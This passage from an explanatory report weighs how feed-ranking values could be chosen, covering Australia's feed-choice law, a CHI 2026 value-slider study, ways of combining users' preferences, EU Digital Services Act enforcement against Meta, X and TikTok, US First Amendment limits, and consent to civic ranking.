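**Public bodies.** A government can require platforms to offer users a choice without saying what a feed should promote. Australia's parliament did this in November 2026 when it passed the Digital Duty of Care law. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) explains that platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose an algorithmic feed or one with only accounts they follow as their default. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new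 law* reports that the Greens had wanted a stricter rule requiring platforms to get a user's explicit consent before showing any algorithmic content. That rule would protect people who ignore the notification.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* quotes Anthony Albanese as saying, "This is not about giving government control, it is about giving people control." Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship". His criticism has little force against the choice of feeds, which favours no viewpoint. It has more force against parts of the law that require someone to judge content, such as by deciding what glorifies crime. The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* reports that platforms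 must protect minors from content that glorifies crime, among other things, or face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater.

The think tank IPPR's *‘Anti-social media’ shows twice as much content from strangers* goes further and recommends a public service platform, led by the BBC and other European broadcasters, that would compete with commercial feeds instead of controlling them. It would also require existing platforms to promote content from charities, community groups and public bodies. That rule might help the tenants' group, but it would also help the council the group accuses of lying, because the council is a public body.

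A citizens' assembly could make the decision instead of ministers or executives. Organisers might draw 100 people by lot to match the public by party, age and region, show them real posts and the results of A/B tests, and ask how much engagement a platform should give up to reduce hostility. The question suits an assembly because it is about values, not technical skill. But a group of 100 would include only about five members of a 5% minority, the assembly's decision would need regular review, and a platform could ignore that decision unless a law or contract made it binding.

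### What people choose when they have a choice

In the second CHI 2026 experiment, 47 participants could move all 19 value sliders. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the resulting feeds with X's own by summing each value's ratings across the 20 posts shown, giving more weight to posts near the top. The largest possible increase for any value was 42.4.

| Group of values | Examples | Average increase |
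|---|---|---|
| Selflessness | Caring, equality, tolerance | 4.47 |
| Openness to change | Independent thought, novelty | 3.83 |
| Stability | Tradition, lawfulness, security of society | 1.31 |
| Personal growth | Achievement, power, wealth | 1.27 |

All four groups rose because re-ranking by values brings up posts that express values of any kind, so the differences between the groups are more informative. People used the controls to see more posts expressing concern for others, which doesn't fit the idea that users given a choice will pick only pleasure and self-interest. But the group that includes lawfulness gained much less, and none of the sliders represented respect for democratic rules.

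Some participants who could move only two or five sliders disliked having to leave out values that mattered to them, while some who could move all 19 felt overwhelmed.

Opinion polls measure a cruder choice, between chronological and algorithmic feeds. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered the poll in August, adds that the preference for chronological order is strongly linked to age. It suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. Alternatively, people who already liked the algorithm may use social media more.

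Majority support for chronological order would not mean that people had endorsed civic ranking, because they may want to see their friends' latest posts without caring about partisan hostility. Chronological order has also had no detectable effect on affective polarization on real platforms, so the choice that Australia will require gives users more control but may do little for goodwill between parties.

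### Why individual choice may not produce a civic benefit

Goodwill between parties is a collective good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they contributed. Someone who turns down partisan attacks in their feed may treat opponents better, but the opponents get much of the benefit. Other people also deal with the consequences when someone keeps the attacks and enjoys them. So even if each person chooses sensibly for themselves, the public can end up with more hostility than most people want.

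The problem is worse if heavy users are the least likely to choose a civic feed. Suppose a platform has 20 heavy users who each see 300 posts a day and 80 light users who each see 50. If 5 of the heavy users and 60 of the light users choose the civic feed, 65% of users have it, but it supplies only 45% of the posts seen each day (4,500 of 10,000).

Surveys give some reason to worry about heavy users. Axios' *Super scrollers sour on democracy* (2026) reports that 57% of American adults who spend at least five hours a day on social media rank democracy as the best form of government, compared with 72% of non-users and 73% of those who use it for less than an hour. Heavy users were also more likely to accept political violence in some circumstances (22% against 8%). These are correlations, so they don't show that social media changed anyone's views. Heavy users also may not affect others much,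 because a person can scroll all day without posting. But if they also choose to keep the most hostile feeds, voluntary controls will miss many of the people it is most important for a civic ranking to reach.

### Combining what people want

A platform that wants one default for everyone could ask users how large the penalty on hostile posts should be and take the average. Suppose half of them want no penalty (L = 0) and half want L = 0.5. The three posts from the earlier example would then get these scores:

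| Setting | Attack (A) | Explanation (B) | Photo (C) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half's choice: L = 0 | 0.340 | 0.110 | 0.100 | A, B, C |
| Second half's choice: L = 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.100 | C, B, A |
| Average: L = 0.25 | 0.184 | 0.094 | 0.100 | A, C, B |

Averaging gives everyone a feed that neither half chose. Both halves rank the calm explanation second, but it comes last under the average because a moderate penalty lowers its rank without changing the attack's.

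Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If the second half asked for L = 1, the average would be 0.5 and everyone would get the feed that the second half really wanted. The median, the middle answer when all are sorted, removes this incentive because someone who already wants more than the median can't raise it by asking for even more. But with the median, a bare majority that agreed on a setting would decide it for everybody.

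With several values, even taking the median weight for each one can produce a feed nobody chose. Suppose one user turns up caring and tradition, another caring and security, and a third tradition and security, each leaving the remaining value at zero. Two of the three users turn up each value, so the median weight is above zero for all three values. A platform could avoid this by asking people to vote on a few complete feeds instead of separate weights. The winner would be a feed that some people had seen and wanted, although whoever drew up the options would have considerable influence.

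Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest combining collective and individual choice. Users would set their own weights, but only within limits based on all users' choices, so that nobody could exclude a competing value entirely. For example, the minimum hostility penalty could be set at the 25th percentile of users' choices. The quarter of users who chose a weaker penalty would have theirs raised to the minimum, and everyone else would keep their own. This would protect some of the collective benefit without giving everyone the same feed, but someone would still have to choose the limits.

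### The law in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms choose a ranking but doesn't prescribe the values behind it. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Articles 34 and 35 require these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 35 lists changes to recommender systems as one possible way to reduce those risks.

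The European Commission can designate a platform as very large if 10% of the EU's population visits it monthly, and then enforces these rules itself (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. A company could present a penalty on anti-democratic posts as a way to reduce risks to civic discourse. The company would still choose the construct and the weight, and the Commission would judge whether its measures were adequate.

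The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands over the option without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Dwangsommen voor Meta tot 10 miljoen euro voor aanpassing Facebook en Instagram*, the setting reverted whenever someone moved to another section or reopened the app. In October 2025, a court ordered Meta to fix this. An appeals court upheld the order in March 2026, found that Meta had made most but not all of the changes, and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

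CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* notes that the ruling covers only Dutch users and that Meta plans to contest it in full proceedings. Bits of Freedom spent months using the apps to check whether Meta was complying. Its August 2026 announcement is titled *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on, the choice is yours, not Meta's"). A legal right to choose a feed does little for users if an app can undo their choice every time it opens.

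The Commission's enforcement has moved slowly toward ranking. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned blue checkmarks, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan for complying. The US government has since joined the legal challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

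Other cases deal with feeds more directly. The European Commission widened an investigation of X's recommender systems to cover the switch to ranking with Grok, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive use, as Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* reports. In November the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* criticised TikTok for leading users into streams of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image.

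None of these findings concerns civic discourse, which would be harder to police because regulators would have to say which political content a feed should show less of. They can describe the harm from repeated videos about self-image without taking sides in politics. Vergnolle (2026) asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* what regulators can achieve on more contested harms if they can't enforce the Act against sexual images of children. The comparison is fair, since people agree much less about what damages public debate than about such images, which almost everyone considers harmful.

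### The First Amendment in the United States

American law gives platforms much more protection from government. Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote posts, partly because legislators believed the companies were suppressing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which hadn't considered everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless explained in the majority opinion that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. A state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of views.

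An American company is therefore free to demote anti-democratic posts or to promote partisan attacks. A state that ordered it to demote anti-democratic posts would probably lose in court.

The protection may not cover every algorithm equally. Kagan left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. A civic objective could therefore have a stronger claim to protection than pure engagement ranking, because it expresses a judgment about content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it has an AI system remove "hateful" posts and the system determines what is hateful. That question bears directly on language-model scoring, and a detailed codebook would help a company argue that people made the choice and the model only applied it.

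Change Research (2026) reports that federal judges have struck down restrictions on algorithmic feeds for young users, though in September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of a similar California law stand. Change Research also found that Americans oppose government oversight of social media, so a public body that set civic weights would face political as well as legal resistance.

### Consent and manipulation

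In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' feeds for a week, without telling them, to see whether the users' own posts would change. Many people were outraged when they learned of the experiment two years later. A civic ranking could attract the same criticism, since it aims to change how readers feel about a political party, and most participants in the X experiment didn't notice any change to their feeds.

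Engagement ranking also affects users' political attitudes without notice, and most users have agreed to nothing more specific than the terms of service. Users in the Twitter audit felt worse about their political opponents after seeing the tweets the algorithm selected. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved people's opinions in a conservative direction.

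A company that promotes an angry post to get replies doesn't need readers to dislike anyone, whereas a civic ranking is meant to change readers' feelings. This difference in intent shrinks once the company knows about the side effect and keeps the ranking anyway, but intent still affects what the system may learn to do. If engineers trained a feed to maximise warmth towards both parties, it could learn to hide accurate reports of corruption because they reduce that warmth. A platform would do better to target contempt and threats in posts, and use readers' feelings only to check the result.

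Philosophers often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. By that standard, demoting an insult is easier to defend than promoting one, because the reader loses a provocation but keeps the argument. Demoting a well-founded accusation is harder to defend, since it removes evidence the reader could have used. The codebook's errors are therefore also an ethical problem, because a platform that mistakes criticism for hostility restricts what people can reason about.

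A civic ranking would be more legitimate if the platform told users what it demotes and why. To test whether the ranking works when users know this, the platform could inform a randomly chosen half of them and see whether the ranking still reduces hostility in that group. If the effect disappeared, the method would depend on keeping people uninformed, which is hard to reconcile with a democratic purpose.

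Asking all users for consent before ranking their feeds by democratic values would respect individual choice best, but people who enjoy posts that attack others would probably refuse. Giving users no choice would take more authority than a company has. A public default that users can switch off is a reasonable compromise, because it would still reach people who never change their settings. Its civic benefit would depend largely on how many of the people who use the platform most switched it off.
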